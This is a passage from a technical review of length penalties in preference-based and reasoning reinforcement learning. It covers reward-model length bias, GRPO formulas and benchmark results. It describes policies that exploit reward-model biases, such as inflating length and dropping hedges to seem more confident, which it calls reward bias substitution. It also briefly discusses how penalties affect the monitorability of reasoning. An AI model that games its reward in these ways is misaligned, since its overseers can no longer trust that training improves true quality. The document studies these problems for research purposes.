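| WebGPT | 100, 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack | 203, 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD | 59, 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

The length-only reward nearly matched the learned one in every setting. A judge's preference for long answers can't fully explain this. On WebGPT, the length-only model won 56% of comparisons with responses averaging 118 tokens, while picking the longest of eight responses from the original model won only 48%, with an average of 141 tokens. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty helped by making the policy lengthen its responses with descriptive text instead of repetition. Without the penalty, the length-only win rate on WebGPT fell to 53%.

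They then tried to counter the bias with a penalty,

$$r' = r + \left(1-\frac{|y|}{N}\right)\sigma$$

where N is a maximum desired length and σ is a running average of the standard deviation of the scores. The constant σ is the same for every response in a batch, so the part that matters is a penalty of σ/N per token. A response of N tokens loses one standard deviation compared with an empty one.

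In two of the three settings, WebGPT and Stack, training with this penalty failed to converge, meaning that the reward did not rise. Training did converge in RLCD, where responses averaged 72 tokens instead of ordinary PPO's 94, but the simulated annotators preferred them to ordinary PPO's only 44% of the time. Singhal and colleagues take the failures as further evidence that PPO had been improving the reward mainly through length. That fits WebGPT, where almost all of the gain came from length, but not Stack, where about half of it did. A run that fails to converge also gives little evidence about whether the penalised optimum would have been good.

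Later runs with a length penalty did train. Lamparth and colleagues describe a 2025 re-evaluation by Miao and colleagues, who used the same penalty with three newer models. The win rate still declined late in training, and the models' remaining problem was that they refused too many requests, which a length penalty does not address.

*AUTORULE* (Wang and Xiong, 2025) directly compares GRPO with and without a length penalty, using Llama-3-8B and one reward model. The penalty lowered the win rate against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 16.1% to 12.5%. The length-controlled win rate, which estimates the result if both sides wrote equally long answers, rose from 15.1% to 16.2%. On MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations scored out of 10, the average fell from 7.68 to 7.29. Whether the penalty helped therefore depends on the measure, and none of the three shows what else changed in the responses.

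### A penalty that lowered accuracy

Lamparth and colleagues measured some of those other changes. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO on general user requests, using an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model and the reward

$$r(x,y)-\lambda\,\frac{|y|}{100}$$

They ran 600 training steps with λ at 0, 4 and 8, which correspond to penalties of 0, 0.04 and 0.08 per token. Each setting had four runs with different random seeds. During training, the policy generated four responses per prompt, of up to 256 tokens each.

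They then tested the models on the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU and on TriviaQA, which has factual questions that the model answers in its own words. For each TriviaQA answer, the model also stated a probability that the answer was right, called its verbalised confidence.

| Measure | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average response, tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
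| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average verbalised confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| AUROC | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy. AUROC measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

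The penalty shortened responses. At λ = 8, it also made the model less accurate on TriviaQA and more confident, and the model's confidence predicted less reliably whether it was right. All these changes were statistically significant. Training without a penalty left confidence and accuracy almost unchanged, so RLHF alone did not cause the changes. MMLU accuracy held steady, but that test requires only a single-letter answer, so it may not detect changes in how the model writes.

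Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution, in which correcting one bias makes the policy exploit another. They explain that the reward model already gives hedged answers lower scores. Fein and colleagues had found that five reward models, including this one, picked the correct answer 22.6% less often on average when that answer began with an expression of doubt. Because hedges also take up tokens, a length penalty increases the reward for dropping them, so the policy's answers become more confident whether or not they are right.

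The experiment supports only part of this explanation. Most of the rise in calibration error came from lower accuracy. Between λ = 0 and λ = 8, average confidence rose by 4 percentage points while accuracy fell by 15. Less hedging would explain the rise in confidence more readily than the fall in accuracy. Lamparth and colleagues did not test whether the reward model favoured confidence in the trained models' own responses, or whether the penalty made the models refuse more questions. The size of the drop in accuracy is also uncertain, because the 95% interval for accuracy at λ = 8 runs from 29% to 52%.

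This reward model also had little length bias to correct, since training without a penalty lengthened responses by only 12 tokens, although the 256-token limit may have restricted the increase. With λ at 4, responses were about as long as before training, and the drop in TriviaQA accuracy was not significant. The penalty did clear damage only when it made responses much shorter than they were before training. This pattern is also consistent with overcorrection, but four runs per setting are too few to rule out harm at λ = 4.

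### Why training did not reach the optimum

Lamparth and colleagues used a β of 0.02, so the penalty per token divided by β is 2 for λ = 4 and 4 for λ = 8. At the KL-regularised optimum, each additional token would divide a response's odds by e² (about 7.4) for λ = 4 and by e⁴ (about 55) for λ = 8. With λ = 8, a 180-token response would be about 2 × 10¹⁷ times less likely than an equally good 170-token response if the reference policy gave them the same probability.

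The penalty doesn't necessarily make empty responses optimal. A 170-token answer still earns more than a 50-token one if the reward model scores it at least 9.6 points higher. But the optimal policy would put nearly all its probability on the few responses with the best balance of score and length. It would also concentrate on a few responses without the penalty, because a one-point difference in score multiplies the odds of one response over another by e⁵⁰.

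The trained models were evidently far from any such policy, since the strongest penalty shortened the average response by only 34 tokens. One reason is the small amount of training. Each run used between 2,400 and 9,600 responses, depending on whether the batch size of four counts responses or prompts. Ziegler and colleagues' small model was still well short of its optimum after 2 million responses. Lamparth and colleagues also trained only a small set of added weights, which limits how far the policy can move. And a policy learns only from responses it writes, so it is slow to find short, high-scoring ones that it almost never produces.

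Even with longer training, GRPO might settle on a policy that differs from the closed-form optimum for the developer's chosen β. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025) shows that dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards changes the effective weight of the KL penalty. As the policy concentrates on one response, the standard deviation shrinks, so the KL penalty counts for less relative to the reward.

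The formula still predicts the direction of the change in length, but it greatly overstates its size after 600 steps. A penalty that looks safe in a short run could have a much larger effect in a longer one.

### How one correction changes other features

The closed form also predicts what a length penalty does to features other than length. Let f be any measurable feature of a response, such as its stated confidence or its accuracy. Differentiating the average of f at the optimum with respect to α gives

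$$\frac{d}{d\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\left[f\right]=-\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{Cov}\left(f,|y|\right)$$

where the average and the covariance are both taken over responses from the current optimum. If longer responses tend to be more accurate, a stronger penalty lowers accuracy. If longer responses tend to hedge more, it raises confidence. This happens even if the reward model is indifferent to hedging, because the penalty alone makes the long, hedged responses less likely.

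Sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, may also be linked to length. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 responses from eight models to Reddit posts in which other users had judged the poster to be at fault. Responses that endorsed the poster's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter, after accounting for the model and the post. Under the formula, a length penalty would therefore make such endorsements more common. Sycophancy did not change significantly in the GRPO experiment, but that experiment tested for something different, whether the model abandoned its answer when the user questioned it.

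Lamparth and colleagues classify the possible outcomes by whether true quality improves and whether another unwanted feature changes.

| True quality | No other unwanted feature changes | Another unwanted feature changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Successful correction | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

They class the run with λ = 8 as harmful substitution, using TriviaQA accuracy as a proxy for true quality and treating confidence as the other unwanted feature. Strictly, the categories describe optimal policies, but the experiment compared policies that were still far from optimal. The definition also counts both increases and decreases in the other feature, so a correction that happened to reduce sycophancy would be classed as a contaminated success.

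Developers normally test a corrected reward model on a fixed set of responses, for example by checking how often it picks the better of two responses. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no such test can distinguish the four main outcomes, even if the testers know every response's true quality.

The proof describes each response by three numbers, which can stand for length, confidence and quality. The learned reward is their sum, and the correction removes length from it. In the test collection the three numbers are uncorrelated, so the correction appears to remove only length. Suppose developers then train four starting models on the corrected reward, and the models differ only in how the three features correlate in their own responses. For the normal distributions used in the proof, removing length lowers the average of another feature by its correlation with length divided by β. With β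 at 1, quality falls by 0.5 if its correlation with length is 0.5, and rises by 0.5 if the correlation is −0.5. Depending on the correlations, confidence and quality can each rise or fall, which gives four possible outcomes, while every result on the test collection stays the same.

This proves only that a fixed test can be misleading. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment with ten reward models in which RewardBench accuracy had a rank correlation of about 0.6 with the quality of the policies that PPO produced. The proof also depends on the test responses differing from the starting model's own. If testers sample from the starting model and know β, they can estimate the outcome by reweighting the samples by exp(reward/β). This estimate becomes unreliable when the optimal policy often writes responses that the starting model rarely writes, as it would in the GRPO experiment.

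### Testing a correction on a trained policy

Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 papers on correcting biases in preference-based training and found that none reported enough evidence to establish a successful correction. In five, quality fell in at least one setting, though for two of these the evidence comes from Lamparth and colleagues' own tests. Twelve reported better policies but did not track enough other features to rule out that one bias had replaced another. The remaining thirteen did not isolate the correction's effect on policy quality. This standard is demanding, and a paper can fall short of it even if its correction worked.

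Park and colleagues' length penalty for DPO is one of the five. In their main comparison, on a dialogue task, models with the penalty and a small β wrote answers as short as those of unpenalised models with a β of 0.5, and their win rates were close to 20% higher. Comparisons between models with the same β are less favourable to the penalty. On summaries with a β of 0.05, it lowered the win rate from about 56% to 45%. Park and colleagues call the decline on summaries statistically insignificant, while Lamparth and colleagues estimate that this particular drop is significant. Each setting had only one training run, so neither judgement accounts for variation between runs.

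Lamparth and colleagues propose testing each correction by training a policy briefly against the original and the corrected reward, or by picking the highest-scoring of many sampled responses under each. Developers would then compare the resulting responses for correctness, length, confidence and sycophancy. Because the outcome depends on the starting model, they recommend repeating the test with at least two models from different families. They also ask developers to report how much the correction changed the spread of the scores, because a change in spread changes the effective β.

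If quality falls, they recommend trying weaker versions of the correction. If some intermediate strength improves on the uncorrected reward, the original correction was too strong. If none does, the correction is removing information that the reward depends on. For a length penalty, this means searching over α. This search requires a measure of true quality that doesn't come from the reward model, and such measures are scarce for the open-ended tasks that need learned rewards. The checks also cover only the features on the developer's list, so a policy may still exploit a feature that isn't listed.

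### Correcting the reward model itself

Some methods remove the length bias from the reward model instead of subtracting a penalty from its score. The simplest method changes the training data. Singhal and colleagues discarded comparisons until longer and shorter responses won equally often. On WebGPT, this cut the correlation between score and length from 0.72 to −0.13, but the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely above chance. Accuracy also fell on Stack, but PPO with the balanced reward model produced shorter responses than ordinary PPO, and the simulated annotators preferred them 57% of the time.

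Other methods change how the reward model learns. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) describes several, including ODIN, which trains separate outputs for quality and length and discards the length output before reinforcement learning. Averaging several reward models can reduce reward hacking, but it can't remove a bias they all share. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.533 between score and length for a standard reward model and 0.468 after its own correction, the lowest of the methods it compared. Most of the correlation remained, though some of it may reflect real quality.

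Fein and colleagues modify the internal activations of a trained reward model. They average the activations for long correct answers and for concise ones, take the difference between the two averages as the direction that represents length, and remove that direction before the model computes its score. In their mathematics test, this largely closed the gap between long and concise answers without lowering accuracy on the concise ones.

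Lamparth and colleagues compared this method with the local regression of Huang, Qiu and colleagues on five reward models, each of which picked the best of 64 responses to general instructions. Averaged over the reward models, local regression cut the size of the correlation between score and length from 0.32 to 0.04 across all prompts, but increased it slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12, among responses to the same prompt. For three of the five reward models, this same-prompt correlation changed from positive to negative. It matters more for training because reinforcement learning also compares responses to the same prompt. The length-controlled win rate against the uncorrected reward model's picks was above 50% for two reward models and below 50% for two others.

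Removing the length direction brought the correlation within prompts closer to zero for all five reward models and gave win rates between 51.5% and 54.4% for four of them. The fifth, from the Allen Institute, had a win rate of only 46.2% even though its correlation shrank from −0.06 to −0.01, so a reward model can become less sensitive to length and still pick worse responses. The team that made the comparison includes three of the method's inventors.

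## Rewarding short correct answers in reasoning training

Unlike a learned reward model, a program that checks answers has no length bias to correct. Models trained against such a checker still write very long reasoning, so developers add length terms to save computing time. Most of these terms are gated so that only correct answers gain from being short. The gate doesn't fully protect accuracy, because a model that reasons less may be right less often.

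### Why the reasoning gets long

*Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) points out that a checker gives the same reward to a correct answer of 50 tokens as to one of 2,000. Extra reasoning therefore doesn't reduce the reward for a correct answer, and training favours it whenever it makes a correct answer even slightly more likely.

Some of the extra reasoning is useful. *L1* (Aggarwal and Welleck, 2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to reason for however many tokens the prompt requests, and each doubling of that length raised its accuracy in mathematics by about the same number of points. Other reasoning is plainly redundant. *DRPO* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding that models like DeepSeek-R1 write about 1,000 tokens to add 2 and 3, while ordinary models need about 10.

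Long answers are also more often wrong. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) found this across six mathematics benchmarks, even among responses that finished well before the token limit. Hard problems make models both reason for longer and fail more often, so the pattern doesn't show that long reasoning causes errors. To separate the effect of length from that of difficulty, researchers have to train otherwise similar models to reason for different lengths.

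### Four length rewards

In the formulas below, R is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and ℓ is the response's length in tokens.

**Kimi k1.5.** Moonshot AI's 2025 reasoning model compares each response with the shortest and longest in its group. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* gives the reward as R + λS, where

$$S=\begin{cases}0.5-\dfrac{\ell-\ell_{\min}}{\ell_{\max}-\ell_{\min}}, & R=1\\[10pt] \min\left(0,\;0.5-\dfrac{\ell-\ell_{\min}}{\ell_{\max}-\ell_{\min}}\right), & R=0\end{cases}$$

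Suppose λ is 1 and the group's lengths run from 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. A correct answer earns 1.5 at 1,000 tokens, 1 at 3,000 and 0.5 at 5,000. A wrong answer earns 0 up to 3,000 tokens, then falls to −0.5 at 5,000. Wrong answers therefore get no bonus for being short but still lose reward for being long. If every response to a problem is wrong, the model can learn only from differences in length. Once the longest responses disappear, the midpoint falls and the pressure to shorten continues.

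**Arora and Zanette's penalty.** Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, close the gate completely and measure length against the other correct answers to the same prompt:

$$R\left(1-\alpha\,\sigma\!\left(\frac{\ell-\text{mean}(x)}{\text{std}(x)}\right)\right)$$

Here σ is the sigmoid, and mean(x) and std(x) are the mean and standard deviation of the lengths of correct answers to prompt x. With α at 0.2, a correct answer of average length earns 0.9 and one that is a standard deviation longer earns about 0.85. Any α below 1 leaves every correct answer with a positive reward, so it still earns more than any wrong one. Using each prompt's mean prevents answers to hard problems from losing more reward just because they need to be longer.

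**L1.** Aggarwal and Welleck add an instruction to the prompt to think for N tokens, with N drawn at random between 100 and 4,000. The first version of their reward is

$$R-\alpha\,|N-\ell|$$

with α at 0.0003, so a response that misses the target by 1,000 tokens in either direction loses 0.3. This penalty has no gate. A correct answer that misses by more than 3,333 tokens earns less than a wrong answer of exactly the right length. A second version, L1-Max, treats N as a maximum and multiplies:

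$$R\cdot\text{clip}\left(\alpha(N-\ell)+0.5,\;0,\;1\right)$$

The clip keeps the second factor between 0 and 1. A correct answer of exactly N tokens receives 0.5, one that is 1,000 tokens shorter receives 0.8, and one that exceeds N by more than 1,667 tokens receives 0. Naver used both rewards to train a commercial model. The *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) describes about 300 steps with the exact-target reward, then about 100 with the maximum-length reward, for budgets from 1,024 to 16,384 tokens.

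**GR³.** Group relative reward rescaling, the method that *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* introduces, divides the reward by a quantity that grows with length:

$$\frac{R}{1+\alpha\,\ell/\bar{\ell}}$$

where ℓ̄ is the group's average length. With α at 0.33, the value used for mathematics, a correct answer of average length earns 0.75 and one twice as long earns 0.60. For right-or-wrong rewards, multiplying is the same as gating. A wrong answer earns 0 whatever the factor, and a correct one earns 1 minus a penalty. The two differ only for graded scores, which have no natural point at which to open a gate.

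### When a gated penalty costs no accuracy

Arora and Zanette analyse a simplified case in which every prompt has at least one correct response and the policy can give each response any probability. The best policy in this case always answers correctly, with or without their gated penalty. The penalty only makes it choose the shortest of the correct responses, which would otherwise earn equal reward.

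Taken literally, this case implies that the best policy doesn't reason at all. A policy that could give any response any probability would write only the final number, since that is the shortest correct response to a competition problem. A real model has to work the number out, and on an unfamiliar problem its chance of success depends on how long it reasons, so the gated penalty trades accuracy for brevity.

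### When accuracy depends on length

Suppose a model that reasons for u thousand tokens answers correctly with probability

$$a\,(1-e^{-u})$$

where a is the accuracy it would reach with unlimited reasoning. This curve is illustrative and not fitted to any model. Most of the recipes in this area use no KL penalty, so the example looks for the length that maximises expected reward alone.

First, subtract 0.1 per thousand tokens from every response, right or wrong. The expected reward is a(1 − e^(−u)) − 0.1u. It peaks where another thousand tokens would add accuracy at a rate of exactly 0.1, which gives

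$$a\,e^{-u}=0.1,\qquad u=\ln(10a)$$

At this length the accuracy is a − 0.1, so the penalty lowers accuracy by 10 percentage points on every problem where a is above 0.1. On harder problems, the best policy doesn't reason and never answers correctly.

Multiplying the reward by (1 − 0.1u) instead gives an expected reward of a(1 − e^(−u))(1 − 0.1u). Because a multiplies the whole expression, it doesn't affect which length is best. The optimum is near 2,180 tokens for every problem, where the model keeps about 89% of its attainable accuracy.

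| Attainable accuracy, a | Additive penalty: best length and accuracy | Multiplicative penalty: best length and accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2,200 tokens, 80% | 2,180 tokens, 80% |
| 50% | 1,610 tokens, 40% | 2,180 tokens, 44% |
| 20% | 690 tokens, 10% | 2,180 tokens, 18% |
| 10% | 0 tokens, 0% | 2,180 tokens, 9% |

The two penalties are almost equivalent on the easiest problem but differ on hard ones, where the additive penalty makes it best for the model to give up. The multiplicative penalty still reduces accuracy. The model would keep 94% of its attainable accuracy at a multiplicative penalty of 0.05 per thousand tokens, and 78% at 0.2.

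A gate protects problems that the model seldom solves, but not problems that need long reasoning. If accuracy rises a quarter as fast, as a(1 − e^(−u/4)), the multiplicative optimum is 3,760 tokens and the model keeps only 61% of its attainable accuracy. Measuring length relative to the group, as GR³ does, avoids this because the factor doesn't change if every response doubles in length. If α is 0.33 and lengths are close to their average, training in this example would settle at about 2,350 tokens on the original problems and 9,400 on the slower ones, and the model would keep about 90% of its attainable accuracy on both. With α at 1, it would keep about 72%.

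An additive penalty can also spare hard problems if it weakens as problems get harder. The adaptive length penalty (ALP) reduces each response's reward by an amount per token, multiplied by the share of responses in the group that are correct. In the example, a rate of 0.1 per thousand tokens times this share produces responses of about 2,400 tokens with 91% of attainable accuracy, except on problems the model almost never solves.

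A plain additive penalty is also safe if the model has no way to give up. Wei and Kim (2026), in *Provable Benefits of RLVR over SFT for Reasoning Models*, represent reasoning as a search for a target at the end of one of W branches. Each branch has K stages, with L parallel links at each stage that tend to lead a retreating model back towards the dead end. The search continues until it reaches the target, so every response is eventually correct and the model can shorten it only by searching better. Wei and Kim proved that training with an outcome reward and a length penalty teaches the model to back out of dead ends. Its average search time grows in proportion to WK, compared with WL^K for a model that only imitated shortest paths. With three branches, three stages and five links per stage, WK is 9 and WL^K is 375.

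### Additive and multiplicative penalties in training

*Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* compared the additive and multiplicative forms directly. Responses quickly became shorter and the task reward fell with every additive weight it tried, while the task reward kept rising with the multiplicative form. Training collapsed with Kimi k1.5's reward, which the paper attributes to the lack of a gate. These results fit the example, although the paper gives no accuracy figures for the collapsed run. They support gating as much as multiplying, since the two are identical when answers are simply right or wrong. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* cites an earlier finding from Short-RL that penalising only correct answers can make training more stable.

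The main mathematics experiment started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model trained to imitate R1's reasoning. The comparison includes DLER, Liu and colleagues' truncation method. Each entry gives accuracy and average number of tokens.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 52.4%, 13,213 | 39.4%, 14,032 | 92.1%, 3,994 |
| GRPO, no length term | 57.1%, 11,079 | 44.7%, 12,540 | 92.1%, 5,006 |
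| GR³ | 60.1%, 7,923 | 46.9%, 8,582 | 94.0%, 1,764 |
| DLER | 49.5%, 3,272 | 35.6%, 3,288 | 93.2%, 1,650 |

GR³ gave shorter responses than plain GRPO and higher accuracy on all three tests. On LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, it scored slightly lower than GRPO (41.6% against 42.4%) but used fewer tokens (7,504 against 10,956). DLER had the shortest responses but lost about 3 points on AIME 2024, where Liu and colleagues' own test had found no loss. The DLER model came from a separate project with a different training setup, so only the comparison between GRPO and GR³ isolates the effect of the length term.

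A sweep over α on the 1.5-billion-parameter version shows how much the strength matters.

| α | AIME 2024 accuracy and tokens | MATH-500 accuracy and tokens |
|---|---|---|
| No length term (GRPO) | 39.6%, 13,054 | 85.6%, 7,138 |
| 0.1 | 43.2%, 10,759 | 88.2%, 3,419 |
| 0.2 | 45.1%, 10,174 | 88.9%, 2,838 |
| 0.33 | 45.2%, 8,381 | 89.3%, 2,214 |
| 0.5 | 40.5%, 7,923 | 87.1%, 1,705 |
| 1.0 | 34.9%, 6,316 | 83.0%, 848 |

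Raising the penalty above 0.33 lowered accuracy, as the example predicts. The example doesn't explain why a moderate penalty gave higher accuracy than no penalty, because in it accuracy never falls as reasoning gets longer. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* suggests that a long response spreads the reward thinly over many unimportant tokens, so shortening it focuses training on the important steps. The 16,384-token limit during training may also have contributed, since responses that run out of tokens earn no reward.

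### The same gated penalty with different results

Arora and Zanette trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B with their penalty for only 100 steps. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, responses became about 50% shorter with similar accuracy. On MATH they became 30% shorter and accuracy fell by 1%. On AIME 2024 they became 16% shorter and accuracy rose slightly. Responses shortened most on the easiest problems, as Arora and Zanette intended.

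In a longer test, *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* found that this penalty reduced accuracy on MATH-500 but not on the harder AIME 2024. After 800 steps on the 1.5-billion-parameter model with α at 0.2, AIME 2024 accuracy was 41.3%, about the same as GRPO's 41.0%. MATH-500 accuracy was 60.5% with an average of 1,265 tokens, compared with 87.2% and 5,788 tokens for GRPO. Even with α at 0.01, MATH-500 accuracy was only 76.0%.

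According to the paper, the cause is the standard deviation in the formula. On easy problems the correct answers become similar in length, so std(x) shrinks. An answer one standard deviation longer than average loses the same reward whether that deviation is 20 tokens or 2,000, so the penalty per token can become very large. GR³ divides by the average length, which doesn't shrink towards zero when responses become similar in length.

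The formula may not be the only cause of the damage. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* used GRPO's advantages, which are divided by the group's standard deviation. When every answer is right, this division can magnify a tiny length term. Arora and Zanette used RLOO, which skips that division. The damage may therefore come from combining their penalty with GRPO, from the longer training, or from both.

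Two other studies found that shortening responses reduced accuracy only slightly. Aggarwal and Welleck's exact-length model scored about 1% below the same model trained without length targets, with most of the gap on AIME, where some problems need very long reasoning. L1-Max closed the gap, often with up to half as many tokens as the exact-length model. When asked for short reasoning, L1-Max averaged 46.2% on four mathematics tests with 720 tokens, while an ordinary Qwen model of similar size scored 41.0% with 752. *Correct, Concise and Complete* (2026) reports that training only on mathematics consistently shortened responses in science, commonsense reasoning, code and long-document tasks, with minimal loss of accuracy.

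### Accuracy often peaks at a middle length

Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, varied the strength of the length penalty while keeping the rest of the training setup as similar as they could. They trained three models of 1.5 to 4 billion parameters on mathematics, and the smallest on code as well. In the smallest model's mathematics runs, they tested Arora and Zanette's penalty, ALP and DRPO, which changes how correct answers are weighted in training. The other runs used ALP or no penalty.

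In most settings, accuracy rose with average response length, peaked, and then levelled off or fell. The clearest case was Qwen3-4B-Base on AIME 2024, where the best ALP run scored 24.7% with about 6,600 tokens, while the run without a penalty scored 19.5% with more than 12,000. Accuracy on two programming benchmarks also peaked and then declined.

The main exception was AIME 2025, the hardest of the four mathematics tests, where Qwen3-4B-Base improved from 13.3% to 21.5% as its responses got longer, and Qwen3-1.7B improved from 27.4% to 35.6%. On the other mathematics tests, Qwen3-1.7B with no penalty matched or slightly outperformed its best penalised run. A penalty that helps on one benchmark can therefore hurt on a harder one.

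Nohara and colleagues ruled out two simple explanations for the smallest model's peak. The peak remained when they doubled the test limit to 64,000 tokens, so the long responses weren't failing mainly because they were cut off. It also remained when they compared runs after equal computing time, which gave the short-response models more training steps. However, they trained each setting only once, so small differences between neighbouring points may be chance.

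They then sampled up to 64 answers to each problem and checked whether the most common one was right. Longer reasoning generally made the most common answer right on more problems, even where the accuracy of single answers had stopped rising or begun to fall. It also made more of the individual answers differ from the most common one. Someone who takes a single answer may therefore do best with moderate reasoning, while someone who samples many answers and takes a majority vote may gain from longer reasoning.

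### Long correct answers that training discourages

A length penalty can lower a correct answer's reward below the group's average, which gives it a negative advantage under GRPO. Li, Chen and colleagues illustrate this with three correct answers of 2,000, 2,500 and 4,000 tokens and three wrong ones. With Arora and Zanette's penalty, the correct answers receive rewards of 0.73, 0.60 and 0.20. The longest one's advantage falls from 1 to −0.17, so training discourages it even though it is correct.

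Those rewards correspond to an α of 1, which is much stronger than the values in most experiments. At an α of 0.2, the longest answer would earn about 0.84 against a group average of 0.45, so its advantage would stay positive. With moderate penalties, correct answers fall below the average mainly when most of the group is correct. Maximising the penalised reward also requires discouraging the longest correct answers in such groups. The danger is that the network will also shorten its reasoning on harder problems, where the same careful reasoning is necessary.

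DRPO avoids negative signals for correct answers altogether. It raises the probability of every correct answer, with weights that depend on length, and separately lowers the probability of wrong answers. Each correct answer's weight is proportional to

$$\exp\left(\frac{1-\ell/C}{\lambda}\right)$$

where C is the maximum length and λ sets how strongly short answers count. With C at 8,000 and λ at 0.1, an extra 1,600 tokens divides the weight by about 7.4. This is the formula for the KL-regularised optimum again. The reward is brevity, and the reference policy is the model's own distribution over correct answers.

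Li and colleagues compared the methods on four mathematics benchmarks, from GSM8K to AIME. On a 7-billion-parameter model, DRPO cut the average length by 51%, from 3,053 tokens to 1,502, with a 2.6% loss in performance. Arora and Zanette's penalty cut it by 38%, from 2,975 tokens to 1,841, with a 7.1% loss. Each percentage is relative to the same method without its length term, which matters because DRPO also uses a different training objective from the others.

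Shortening responses again reduced accuracy least on easy problems. On GSM8K, DRPO cut the 1.5-billion-parameter model's responses from 1,563 tokens to 356 with a 1.1% loss in accuracy, and losses were larger on harder tests. On logic puzzles about who is lying, responses shrank from 2,095 tokens to 1,400 while accuracy rose from 97.2% to 97.4%.

Nohara and colleagues found less difference between the methods. On the 1.5-billion-parameter model, DRPO, ALP and Arora and Zanette's penalty showed a similar relationship between length and accuracy. Nohara and colleagues allowed responses of up to 16,000 tokens in training, while Li and colleagues allowed 8,000, so DRPO's advantage may depend on the setup.

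### Graded scores on open-ended tasks

Multiplying the reward by a length factor stops wrong answers from gaining by being short only if they earn zero. With graded scores, a shorter response can earn a higher reward than a better one. Suppose one response scores 0.80 and is 20% longer than average, while another scores 0.78 and is 20% shorter. With α at 0.3, GR³ gives the first a reward of 0.59 and the second 0.63.

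This caused little trouble in GR³'s chat experiments, where GR³ raised Qwen3-8B's score on Arena-Hard-Auto with almost no increase in length. But those runs used an α of only 0.00133, far below the value for mathematics.

In *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude*, Weng, Bi and colleagues (2026) applied GR³ with stronger compression (α = 0.3) to stored responses and counted how often it changed the sign of an advantage. Averaged over three reward sources, the sign changed for 11.7% of responses with graded scores, but for only 0.3% after they converted the same scores to pass or fail.

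Their alternative, QGLAS, calculates advantages from quality alone. Among the responses with positive advantages, it then adds a bonus to those that are shorter than average, so length never makes training favour a response of below-average quality. The bonus is larger when the responses with positive advantages are close in quality. If all the responses in a group score the same, none has a positive advantage and QGLAS adds no bonus.

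The table gives average scores on tests of instruction following, difficult user requests and creative writing, along with average token counts. GRLC is a length reward from NVIDIA that also accepts graded scores.

| Training | Qwen3-4B | GLM-4.7-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.5, 3,792 tokens | 43.0, 6,571 tokens |
| Quality reward only | 32.0, 4,207 tokens | 60.3, 7,199 tokens |
| GR³ | 29.2, 2,824 tokens | 55.1, 4,780 tokens |
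| GRLC | 29.1, 2,877 tokens | 54.8, 4,935 tokens |
| QGLAS | 32.3, 2,845 tokens | 60.0, 4,904 tokens |

At about 30% compression, QGLAS kept 98% to 102% of the improvement from training on quality alone, while GR³ and GRLC kept 68% to 76%. The Qwen results average three training runs, but each GLM result comes from one. The comparison also put GR³ at a disadvantage, because its α for Qwen was more than 200 times the value in its own chat experiments. GR³'s designers choose α so that a typical good response keeps a non-negative advantage, so they might not have accepted a penalty this strong.

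Weng and colleagues also tested whether the sign changes caused the loss of quality. Setting the reversed advantages to zero during GR³ training on Qwen3-4B raised the share of the improvement that survived from 75.5% to 86.8% at almost the same length, so sign changes explain part of the loss. The size of the bonus also matters, because a version of QGLAS with a fixed bonus changed no signs but kept only 82.0% of the improvement.

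### Effects on readability and monitoring

There is little evidence on whether length penalties make written reasoning less readable or less useful for monitoring, and individual examples conflict. On one difficult problem, Li and colleagues' model without a length term wrote 4,497 tokens, including 78 words such as "wait" and 19 statements of the answer, six of them wrong. The DRPO model's solution took 455 tokens, stated the correct answer twice, and is easier to follow.

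*Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* gives an example of the opposite from its 800-step run with Arora and Zanette's penalty. The problem was to rotate the complex number 7 + 2i by 90° anticlockwise. The model's entire reasoning was one line of incorrect trigonometry, and it answered −2i instead of the correct −2 + 7i.

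## How GRPO's normalisation changes the strength of a length term

GRPO converts rewards into advantages before using them, and this step can magnify a length penalty or cancel out its coefficient. A penalty of 0.0002 per token therefore does not by itself determine how strongly training favours short answers. GRPO's standard update also affects length even when the reward does not depend on it.

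### When every answer is correct, the penalty weight cancels

With a right-or-wrong reward, a group of answers produces no update if all of them are correct or all are wrong. Bay and Yearick (2026) estimate in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that this would happen in 44% of groups of eight answers, based on the measured solve rates of 215,608 mathematics problems.

A length penalty makes the all-correct groups count. Suppose a correct answer of L tokens earns 1 − αL. Chang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *APR*, worked out what GRPO does with these rewards. Subtracting the group mean removes the 1 and leaves −α times each answer's distance from the average length. The standard deviation of the rewards is α times the standard deviation of the lengths, so α cancels:

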